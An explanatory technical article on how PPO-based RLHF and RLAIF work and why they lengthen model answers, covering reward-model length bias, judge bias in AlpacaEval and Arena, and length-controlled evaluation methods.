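# Controlling response length in RLHF and RLAIF with reward shaping and critic pretraining

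## How PPO trains a language model on feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the answers instead of people. Early work in 2019 and 2020 applied RLHF to text generation and summarization. RLHF later helped turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

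Models trained with this method tend to write longer answers, and the extra length often adds little. This happens partly because answers can score higher just for being long, and partly because of how the algorithm spreads one score for a whole answer over its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The algorithm has usually been proximal policy optimization (PPO), and most remedies for long answers change either a part of PPO or the reward it uses.

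### From example answers to a reward model

A pretrained model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer and then stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on example answers. Each example ends with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so the model learns when to stop as well as what to write. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for the training described below.

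The next step is to collect preferences. A judge sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In RLHF, the judge is a person. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered 64,832 of these comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Their hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful labels are noisy.

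In RLAIF, a prompted language model labels the preferences instead of a person, and the rest of the pipeline is the same as in RLHF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) showed an off-the-shelf language model a text and two numbered answers, and read off the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as its next token. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, they did this once in each order and averaged the results into a soft label such as 60/40. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for summaries from a model trained on human labels. When the two were compared directly, evaluators preferred them equally often. Lee and colleagues used a simpler relative of PPO for the reinforcement learning step, so their result is evidence for AI labels and not for any particular algorithm.

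The reward model learns from these pairs. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that gives one number, RM(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which every competitor has a hidden strength and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exponentials of scores, this becomes

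P(A preferred to B) = σ(RM(x, A) − RM(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(RM(x, chosen) − RM(x, rejected)).

A pair costs 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so preference data cannot determine where zero should be. Developers have to choose the zero point themselves. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The loss also has no term for length, and if the judges tend to prefer longer answers, the reward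 model can learn that preference.

### The reward at each token

The language model becomes the policy, π, which gives each possible next token a probability. It begins as a copy of the SFT model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state sₜ is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action aₜ is the next token. Adding that token gives the next state, and a finished answer of T tokens is one episode.

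The reward model judges finished answers only, so its score arrives once, at the end. A policy free to chase that score would drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. To hold it back, training subtracts a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues write the total reward as

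R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. That gives the per-token reward:

rₜ = −β [log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log π_SFT(aₜ|sₜ)], plus RM(x, y) if aₜ is the last token.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses an early form of this penalty, with β either held constant or adjusted during training to keep the divergence at a target. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at each token.

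*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of the 2020 summarization work, lists the reward for each token in one summary. The EOS token gets the reward model's score of 4.50, and every other token gets only a KL penalty. These penalties are small. At the paper's setting of β = 0.05, a token twice as likely under the policy as under the SFT model gets a penalty of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A token that has become less likely gets a small bonus instead, but the average penalty over the policy's own samples cannot be negative.

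### The critic and the advantage

A single score of 4.50 for a 200-token answer doesn't show how much each token contributed. The simplest method is to credit every token equally, which is correct on average but very noisy, because a good token in a poor answer gets the same low credit as the rest. PPO adds a critic, V(sₜ), a network that takes a partly written answer and predicts how much reward is still to come. It is trained to reduce the squared difference between that prediction and the reward that followed. Developers usually initialize the critic with the reward model's weights.

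The critic makes it possible to grade single tokens. The temporal-difference error compares the forecast before a token with the forecast after it, plus any reward the token brought:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

A discount factor γ below 1 would shrink later rewards. For language models, γ is commonly 1, so a score counts in full however long the answer is. V is 0 after the last token because there are no more rewards to predict.

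A single error is a shaky grade, because it depends wholly on two predictions by a network that may be wrong. One can look further ahead instead and add the next error, and the next. If the sum runs to the end of the answer, all the forecasts in between cancel, and what remains is the actual reward minus V(sₜ). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, working on simulated walking robots, took a weighted average of all these horizons, from one step to the last. The algebra collapses into a short formula for the advantage, the estimate of how much better a token turned out than the critic expected:

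Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

This is generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, and λ sets how far back from the end of an answer credit reaches. At λ = 1 the estimate is noisy but correct on average, however bad the critic is. Lowering λ reduces the noise but makes the estimate rely more on the critic, until at λ = 0 it depends on the critic entirely. Schulman and colleagues show that λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, which is a serious limitation early in a language model's training. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default.

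### A four-token answer by hand

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the policy answers "It is Canberra" and stops. The response has three word tokens and an EOS token, and the reward model gives it a score of 1. This is the first batch of training, so the policy still equals the SFT model and every KL penalty is 0. The critic's forecasts, invented for this example, are 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after "It", 0.4 after "It is", and 0.7 after "It is Canberra".

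| Token | V(sₜ) | rₜ | δₜ (same as Aₜ at λ = 0) | Aₜ at λ = 0.95 | Aₜ at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.438 | 0.5 |
| is | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.356 | 0.4 |
| Canberra | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.6 |
| EOS | 0.7 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

It is easiest to fill in the λ = 0.95 column from the bottom, since each advantage equals the token's own error plus 0.95 times the advantage below it:

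- EOS: 0.3
- Canberra: 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.585
- is: −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.585 = 0.356
- It: 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.356 = 0.438

In the row for "is", the critic's forecast dipped for no good reason. With λ = 0, training would penalize this harmless word in a correct answer, but with λ = 0.95 the good ending outweighs the dip.

The weight on the final error shrinks by 5% with every token of distance. The reduction is small across four tokens, but in a long answer, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the error, or about 0.6%. The grades of early tokens in a long answer therefore depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's forecast and very little on the score itself.

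### The clipped update

The advantages say which way to move each token's probability. PPO's own contribution is to limit how far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the ratio ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ), where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch of answers, and maximize the average over tokens of

min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ).

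The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If "Canberra" had probability 0.30 when the policy wrote it, its positive advantage means the objective rises with that probability up to 0.36 and is flat beyond. With a negative advantage, the objective would rise as the probability fell to 0.24 and be flat below that. If other changes to the network have moved the probability in the wrong direction, taking the minimum leaves the correction unclipped. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit averaged −0.39.

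In each round of training, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, the SFT model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic estimates the expected reward. PPO computes the advantages, updates the policy and critic a few times on the same batch, and starts again with fresh answers. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 answers, four passes over each, and a million answers in all. They also rescaled the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a common step called whitening, so each token's advantage is relative to the rest of the batch.

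PPO uses four large models at once, so it takes a lot of compute. The best-known alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 13-billion-parameter models across five preference datasets. PPO had a small advantage, scoring 0.7 points higher on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

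Lambert notes that many teams now take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is still 1 when they take that step, so clipping has no effect and the KL penalty is the main limit on how far the model moves.

### Stopping is an action

PPO training has no setting for the length of an answer, apart from an upper cap on generation. The EOS token is one of many thousands in the vocabulary, and the policy gives each of them some probability at every step. In the setup of Stiennon and colleagues, an episode ends when the policy outputs EOS. An 80-token answer is therefore 79 choices of other tokens followed by a choice of EOS, and PPO adjusts all 80 by the same rule.

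Whether PPO encourages a model to stop depends on the critic as well as the reward. The EOS token's advantage is the reward model's score, minus any KL penalty, minus the critic's last prediction. In the example, this was 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so PPO makes stopping after "Canberra" more likely. If the critic had predicted 1.4 at that point, the same answer with the same score would have had an advantage of −0.4, and PPO would have made stopping there less likely.

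Updates to other tokens also change the probability of EOS, because probabilities must sum to 1. A gradient step on a token with advantage Aₜ lowers the logit of every other token b by an amount proportional to Aₜπ(b|sₜ). EOS has a sizeable probability after a complete sentence, but the policy may start another sentence instead. If the first token of that sentence gets a positive advantage, the policy becomes less likely to stop there next time.

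Small changes in the probability of stopping can change length noticeably. If a model stops with the same probability at every token, its answers average 100 tokens when that probability is 1% and 125 when it is 0.8%. At 0.8%, PPO's clip with ε = 0.2 removes the incentive to lower the probability further in that round. Real models mostly stop at the ends of sentences, but the same arithmetic applies if length is counted in sentences instead of tokens.

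A language model has to learn when to stop, and mishandling the EOS token can prevent this. Many programmers reuse the token as padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length. Fine-tuning ignores padding, so it also ignores the EOS token, and Huang and colleagues warn that the resulting model often keeps writing without stopping. When they used a separate padding token, their final models always learned to end their summaries. The reward model also needs the EOS token because it learns to score answers only at that token. An answer that reaches the length cap without one has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1. This encourages the policy to finish before the cap, provided that finished answers usually score above −1.

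### Methods without a critic

Several methods drop the critic and compare whole answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples K answers and sets each one's advantage to its score minus the average score of the other K − 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and which became popular for training reasoning models, subtracts the whole group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipped ratio. With four answers that score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best one gets an advantage of 2 − 2/3 = 1.33 under RLOO and (2 − 1) / 0.71 = 1.41 under GRPO. ReMax subtracts the score of a single baseline answer, which the policy produces greedily by always taking its most probable token. RLOO includes the KL penalty in the score, as PPO does, while GRPO normally adds it to the loss as a separate term. In their standard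 form, all of these methods give every token of an answer the same advantage, including the EOS token. They therefore need no λ and avoid errors from a critic's predictions, but they can't credit a good opening while discouraging the paragraphs that follow it.

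## Why feedback training lengthens answers

PPO makes an answer more likely when it scores above the critic's forecast, so if longer answers tend to score higher, the policy learns to write longer ones. Researchers noticed the growth early. Stiennon and colleagues reported it for summaries in 2020, but later papers mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, went looking for the source. They followed the preference for length from the labelled pairs, through the reward model, to the trained policy, and concluded that the reward model was the main cause. (The algorithm can also change length by itself, as the next section explains.)

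### A slight lean in the labels

The experiments used three public datasets of preferences about helpfulness. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, and people chose the better answer in each pair. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies. A language model wrote one reply in each pair under a prompt for good answers and the other under a prompt for unhelpful ones, and the first counts as the better one without anyone judging the replies.

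In the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD preference datasets, the preferred answer is the longer one slightly more often than not. Always picking the longer answer would be right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

A reward model can learn even this small preference for longer answers. If its only input were which of two answers was longer, it would minimize the Bradley-Terry loss by scoring the longer answer log(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 higher on WebGPT and 0.54 higher on RLCD. Differences of this size matter little in any one comparison, but they favor the longer answer on every prompt, so a policy can raise its reward each time it writes more.

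Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from Llama-7B, and then ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter SFT model. To measure how closely reward followed length, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between reward and length within each set. A value of 1 would mean reward rises in a straight line with length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
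|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

In the WebGPT column, the longer answer is the preferred one in less than 56% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlate with length at 0.72. The reward model's accuracy is only about 6 percentage points higher than that of always choosing the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues increased the reward model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy rose only slightly.

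### A few easy pairs

To investigate why a reward model exaggerates a preference for longer answers that is weak in its data, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs (passes over the data). For every training pair, they recorded the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. They averaged this difference over all epochs but the first and called the result the model's confidence in the pair. A large positive value means that the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and a large negative value means that it ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin.

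Most pairs had a confidence near zero, meaning the reward model had hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and calculated how often people had preferred the longer answer in each group. This share rose almost linearly with confidence. People had usually preferred the longer answer in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter answer in pairs it got confidently wrong by favoring the longer one. The pattern was clearest in WebGPT.

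A minority of pairs, which are easy because length reveals the preferred answer, seem to supply most of what the reward model learns. The loss function makes this plausible. At the start of training, all scores are about equal, so every pair has about the same influence on the network. The preference depends on a factual error in one pair, tone in another, and a labeler's mistake in a third, and the updates from such pairs partly cancel. Length differs in nearly every pair and is easy for a network to represent, so the small updates related to length add up.

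Two further checks on RLCD fit this account. When the researchers removed the uncertain pairs in the middle and trained on the rest, the model still learned a strong length correlation. When they removed the easy pairs, the remaining ones clustered near zero confidence, much as in WebGPT. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because reward models trained only on low-confidence pairs kept some length bias, which they shouldn't if the easy pairs were the whole cause. On Stack the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy also dropped, from 70% to 59.5%. On WebGPT the correlation only fell from 0.72 to 0.67. Balancing RLCD so that longer and shorter answers won equally often still left a correlation of 0.62.

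### How much of the reward gain is length

During PPO, the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and RLCD replies grew by more than half. Stack answers grew less, but they had little room to lengthen because the SFT model's answers already averaged 203 tokens and the cap was 256.

Rewards also rose, and some of that rise could reflect better answers. To separate that part from the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of the SFT model and the PPO policy within each bucket. They averaged the differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

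In an invented example, 90% of the SFT model's answers are short, and 90% of the trained policy's answers are long. Short answers earn an average reward of 0 when the SFT model writes them and 0.1 when the policy does, while long answers earn 1.0 and 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.1 to 1.0, a gain of 0.9. Within each length bucket, the policy's average is only 0.1 higher. This non-length gain is 11% of the total, and the other 89% comes from writing more long answers and fewer short ones.

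On WebGPT, the total reward gain was 0.82 and the non-length gain was 0.02, which the paper reports as 2.0% of the total. The non-length gain was 0.25 out of 0.94 (27%) on RLCD and 0.48 out of 0.89 (53%) on Stack. The share may be higher on Stack because answers there were already near the length cap, so PPO had to increase reward in other ways. Singhal and colleagues add that factors other than length may matter more for technical questions.

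The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain. A length bucket can show improvement only if it contains answers from both models, and on WebGPT and Stack the two models' answer lengths hardly overlapped. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, which stayed closer to the SFT model's lengths. The non-length share of the gain was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. In both measurements, length accounts for most of the gain on two of the three datasets.

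Two other results from the paper suggest that the preferences are responsible for the longer answers more than the algorithm is. DPO, which doesn't use PPO, also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD. And PPO did not change the length of answers when it used a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness preferences, although the answers did start to look strange in other ways. That model's reward had a correlation with length of about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is usually harmless. Changes to PPO, such as a length penalty, reward scaling or a heavier KL penalty, generally made answers shorter than standard PPO did, but the answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

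### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also threw the reward model away and ran PPO on a formula:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

The reward depends only on the answer's length. It peaks at 1 when the answer has L tokens and falls at the same rate as the answer gets shorter or longer than that. L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

For comparison, they also sampled eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model, without further training, and kept the longest. AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, then compared each system's answers with ordinary SFT answers on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average tokens in brackets.

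| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, the reward models, trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, did about as well as a reward that only counted tokens. A win over the SFT model had been the standard evidence that RLHF works, but training with the token-count reward, which has no information about quality, produced the same win.

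The results in the table don't suggest that the judges simply preferred longer answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the reward models than against the judges. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens and lost slightly to ordinary answers. The policy trained on length alone won 56% of the time with only 118 tokens, 18 more than the SFT model, so training must have changed something else about the text. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is responsible. Repetition is the easiest way to lengthen an answer, but repetitive text is improbable under the SFT model and so incurs a large KL penalty. A policy that has to write longer but still plausible text may add description instead. The runs without a KL penalty are consistent with this, since they gave longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD and won less often.

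### Human and AI judges

The judges do have a length bias of their own, however, and it shows up in people as well as in language models.

The largest public record of human preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry regression to the votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang first published in August 2024, added the difference in answer length to this regression, along with counts of Markdown headers, lists and bold text. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. Once the regression controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

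In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji counts and emotional tone to the same regression. Answer length still had the largest positive coefficient among the formatting and tone features, at 0.238, followed by headers at 0.029. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.238 means that a normalized length difference of one unit gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even match.

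The evidence that AI judges favor longer answers comes closer to an experiment. AlpacaEval, a benchmark widely used to develop chat models, uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same models to answer either "with as much detail as possible" or as concisely as they could while keeping all necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50% against itself by definition, scored 64.3% when asked for detail and 22.9% when asked to be concise. Claude 2.1 scored 24.4% with the detailed prompt and 9.2% with the concise one. Changing one sentence in the prompt therefore affected the score more than many differences between models did. AlpacaEval's designers had originally left length uncorrected because human judges had shown similar biases in their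 data, but developers had a reason to exploit the bias once the benchmark became a public leaderboard.

Reward models learn to favor longer answers from both human and AI judgments. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary reward model on human rankings from the OpenAssistant dataset. On test pairs, it scored the preferred answer higher 86.8% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one, which is worse than guessing. Its overall accuracy of about 70% hid this because the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs.

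In RLAIF, a bias toward longer answers can pass from one model to another. Starling-RM-34B is a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings, and its developers warn on the model card that it probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including the one for longer responses.

### When the longer answer is better

None of this proves that the extra length is worthless. One WebGPT example in *A Long Way to Go* is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet can separate. The SFT model answers "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO, the model correctly picks iron nails and aluminium nails, then adds several sentences about magnetic sorting, glass, cups, salt and sand. A judge would be right to prefer the second answer because its first line is correct, but in the data that preference counts as another win for the longer answer.

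Longer answers can also be better. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation adds both tokens and quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) accounts for this by splitting the win rate under AI judges into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, toxicity and consistency, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. In the paper's controlled experiments, length affected the judge's choice through information mass. On this view, a judge that picks the longer answer is often responding to real content, though it may be more than the user wanted.

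The non-length reward gain excludes any improvement that comes with a longer answer. If PPO taught a model to add a useful second example, the answer would move to a higher length bucket, and the whole improvement would count as a length effect. The 2% on WebGPT therefore means that the reward model gave almost no credit for improvements that left length unchanged. The other 98% could include useful content as well as padding. The prompting experiment has a similar weakness, since a request for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

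A clean test would vary length at random while keeping quality fixed, which is hard to do with text. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and say they want to run randomized trials. For now, most studies only compare the quality of two systems' answers at the same length.

### Plotting score against length

Buckets are the simplest way to compare at equal length, but they fail when the two systems rarely write answers of similar length. *ODIN* avoids this problem by comparing training methods instead of single models. Different settings of the same method produce policies that write answers of different lengths. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with each method, evaluated up to three checkpoints from each run, and plotted each checkpoint's score against its average answer length. The upper edge of a method's points, called the Pareto front, shows the best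 score that the method reached at each length. One method beats another if its front is higher at the same length.

The score comes from comparisons with the SFT model, here Vicuna-7B, on 300 prompts:

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons.

A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties scores 50 + 100 × (150 − 90)/300 = 70. A policy that won every comparison would score 150, so the score isn't a percentage, despite its name. GPT-4 rated each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and an answer counted as the winner only if it won both times or won once and tied once.

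The researchers also checked the results with people. Because length can also bias human raters, they picked policies from each front to form three groups with roughly equal average lengths within each group, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. The shortest length matches that of the SFT model. Eight college students compared the answers to 60 prompts in each group, under guidelines that listed brevity as a criterion.

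The plot avoids the common trick of reporting a higher win rate without mentioning that the answers have doubled in length. However, it takes a lot of compute because every point is a trained model. A front also consists of the best results, so a method with more runs is more likely to produce a good result by chance. Chen, Zhu and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the baseline methods the larger search. Two policies with the same average length can still differ on individual prompts. One might write 240 tokens for everything, and the other 40 for a simple question and 440 for a hard one.

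### Correcting a win rate by regression

If retraining is impractical, one can estimate what the win rate would have been at equal length, as Lee and colleagues did in their comparison of RLAIF and RLHF. Their summaries averaged 164 characters after RLAIF, 161 after RLHF and 132 from the SFT model, so the human evaluators might have been rewarding length. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict an evaluator's preference from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for a ratio of 1.

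Correcting for length lowered the win rate against the SFT model from 71% to 59% for RLAIF and from 73% to 61% for RLHF. Each method lost slightly more than half of its lead over 50%, and the two remained about equal. In helpful dialogue the win rates fell much less, from 63% to 61% for RLAIF and from 64% to 61% for RLHF. By contrast, the correction raised the share of harmless answers from 88% to 91% for RLAIF and from 76% to 78% for RLHF. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, neither method showed a meaningful improvement over the SFT model after the correction, and the researchers left the dataset out of their main results. They also note that the correction works only if the regression has captured the true relationship between length and preference.

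The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval rests on a fuller regression. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, Dubois and colleagues predict the probability that the judge prefers m as

σ( θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ ),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The first part, θₘ − θ_b, is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second part, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so that an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76 of the maximum effect and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96. The last part allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline.

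After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ( θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ ).

If a model is exactly as good as the baseline but its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.5, the judge prefers the model with probability σ(0.5 × 0.76) = 59%, ignoring the instruction term. Removing the length term gives σ(0) = 50%. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself, and if A beats B 60% of the time, B beats A 40% of the time. Dividing the win rate by length would not guarantee these properties.

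The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one, instead of from 22.9% to 64.3%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places on the leaderboard. A Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and fell eight places. The biggest losses were among open models that had gone through RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias.

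With the correction, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, although the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Agreement with Arena also can't show that a metric is free of length bias, because Arena's votes are themselves biased towards length, as Li and colleagues found a few months later. The increase more likely means that GPT-4 Turbo had given length more weight than Arena's users did, and that the correction brought its judgments closer to theirs.

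### What the regression misses

The correction treats length as a nuisance variable. If a model's answers are better because they include more, the length term can absorb part of that advantage, which lowers the model's corrected score. Dubois and colleagues say they assume the goal is to compare the models as if their answers were the same length.

The regression also needs variety in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that one can estimate the effect of length on a model's win rate only if the model writes some long answers and some short ones, a condition statisticians call positivity. AlpacaEval does not check for it. If a model's answers are all longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the length term in the formula is the same for every instruction, and no amount of data can separate it from θₘ. The paper suggests prompting such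 models for shorter or longer answers until there is enough variety.

A developer can even exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers, cut the bad ones to a few characters, and left intact only those that beat the baseline at about the same length. A simple regression then attributed the failures to shortness and predicted an excellent result at equal length, so a true win rate of 3.7% became a length-controlled 25.9%. They responded by adding a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's quality first and to length second. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. Under another proposed correction, which averages the win rates on longer and on shorter answers, the same manipulation raised the score by 40.8 points.

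The method doesn't correct other biases, such as a judge's preference for lists or for its own answers, unless someone adds a term for them. Dubois and colleagues tested it only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and all in English.

### What evaluators use in 2025 and 2026

The main public rankings by human vote have adopted the regression approach. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind Arena's rankings, includes an extension of the Bradley-Terry model for features such as style. Arena measures length a little differently from AlpacaEval, dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens then counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Scale AI takes a similar approach in its own ranking by user votes, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists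 response length, Markdown formatting and loading time as the factors it controls for.

Evaluators have also learned that a correction for one kind of task may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company made plain Bradley-Terry the default again for ranking search models, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of mid-conversation comparison and found two more biases. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

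Arena relies less on votes when it ranks agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The agent ranking it launched in June 2026 uses what happens during real sessions, including whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or have to retry.

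## What a constant added to the reward does

Preference data determine only the differences between scores, so two reward models trained on the same comparisons could give scores that differ by 1 on every answer. Adding a constant like this can affect length, depending on which answers or tokens receive it. The table shows what three kinds of constant add to the total reward.

| Constant | 50-token answer | 200-token answer | Answer cut off at 1,000 tokens |
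|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for every answer that ends with EOS | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 for every token | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

Adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't favour any answer over another. Adding a positive constant only when an answer ends properly favours finishing before the limit, and adding one for every token favours longer answers. However, even a constant that every answer receives can change length during PPO training, because of how GAE spreads a reward over the tokens.

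### The same constant for every answer

RLHF trades reward against the KL penalty. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for the policy that makes this trade best:

π(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(RM(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels.

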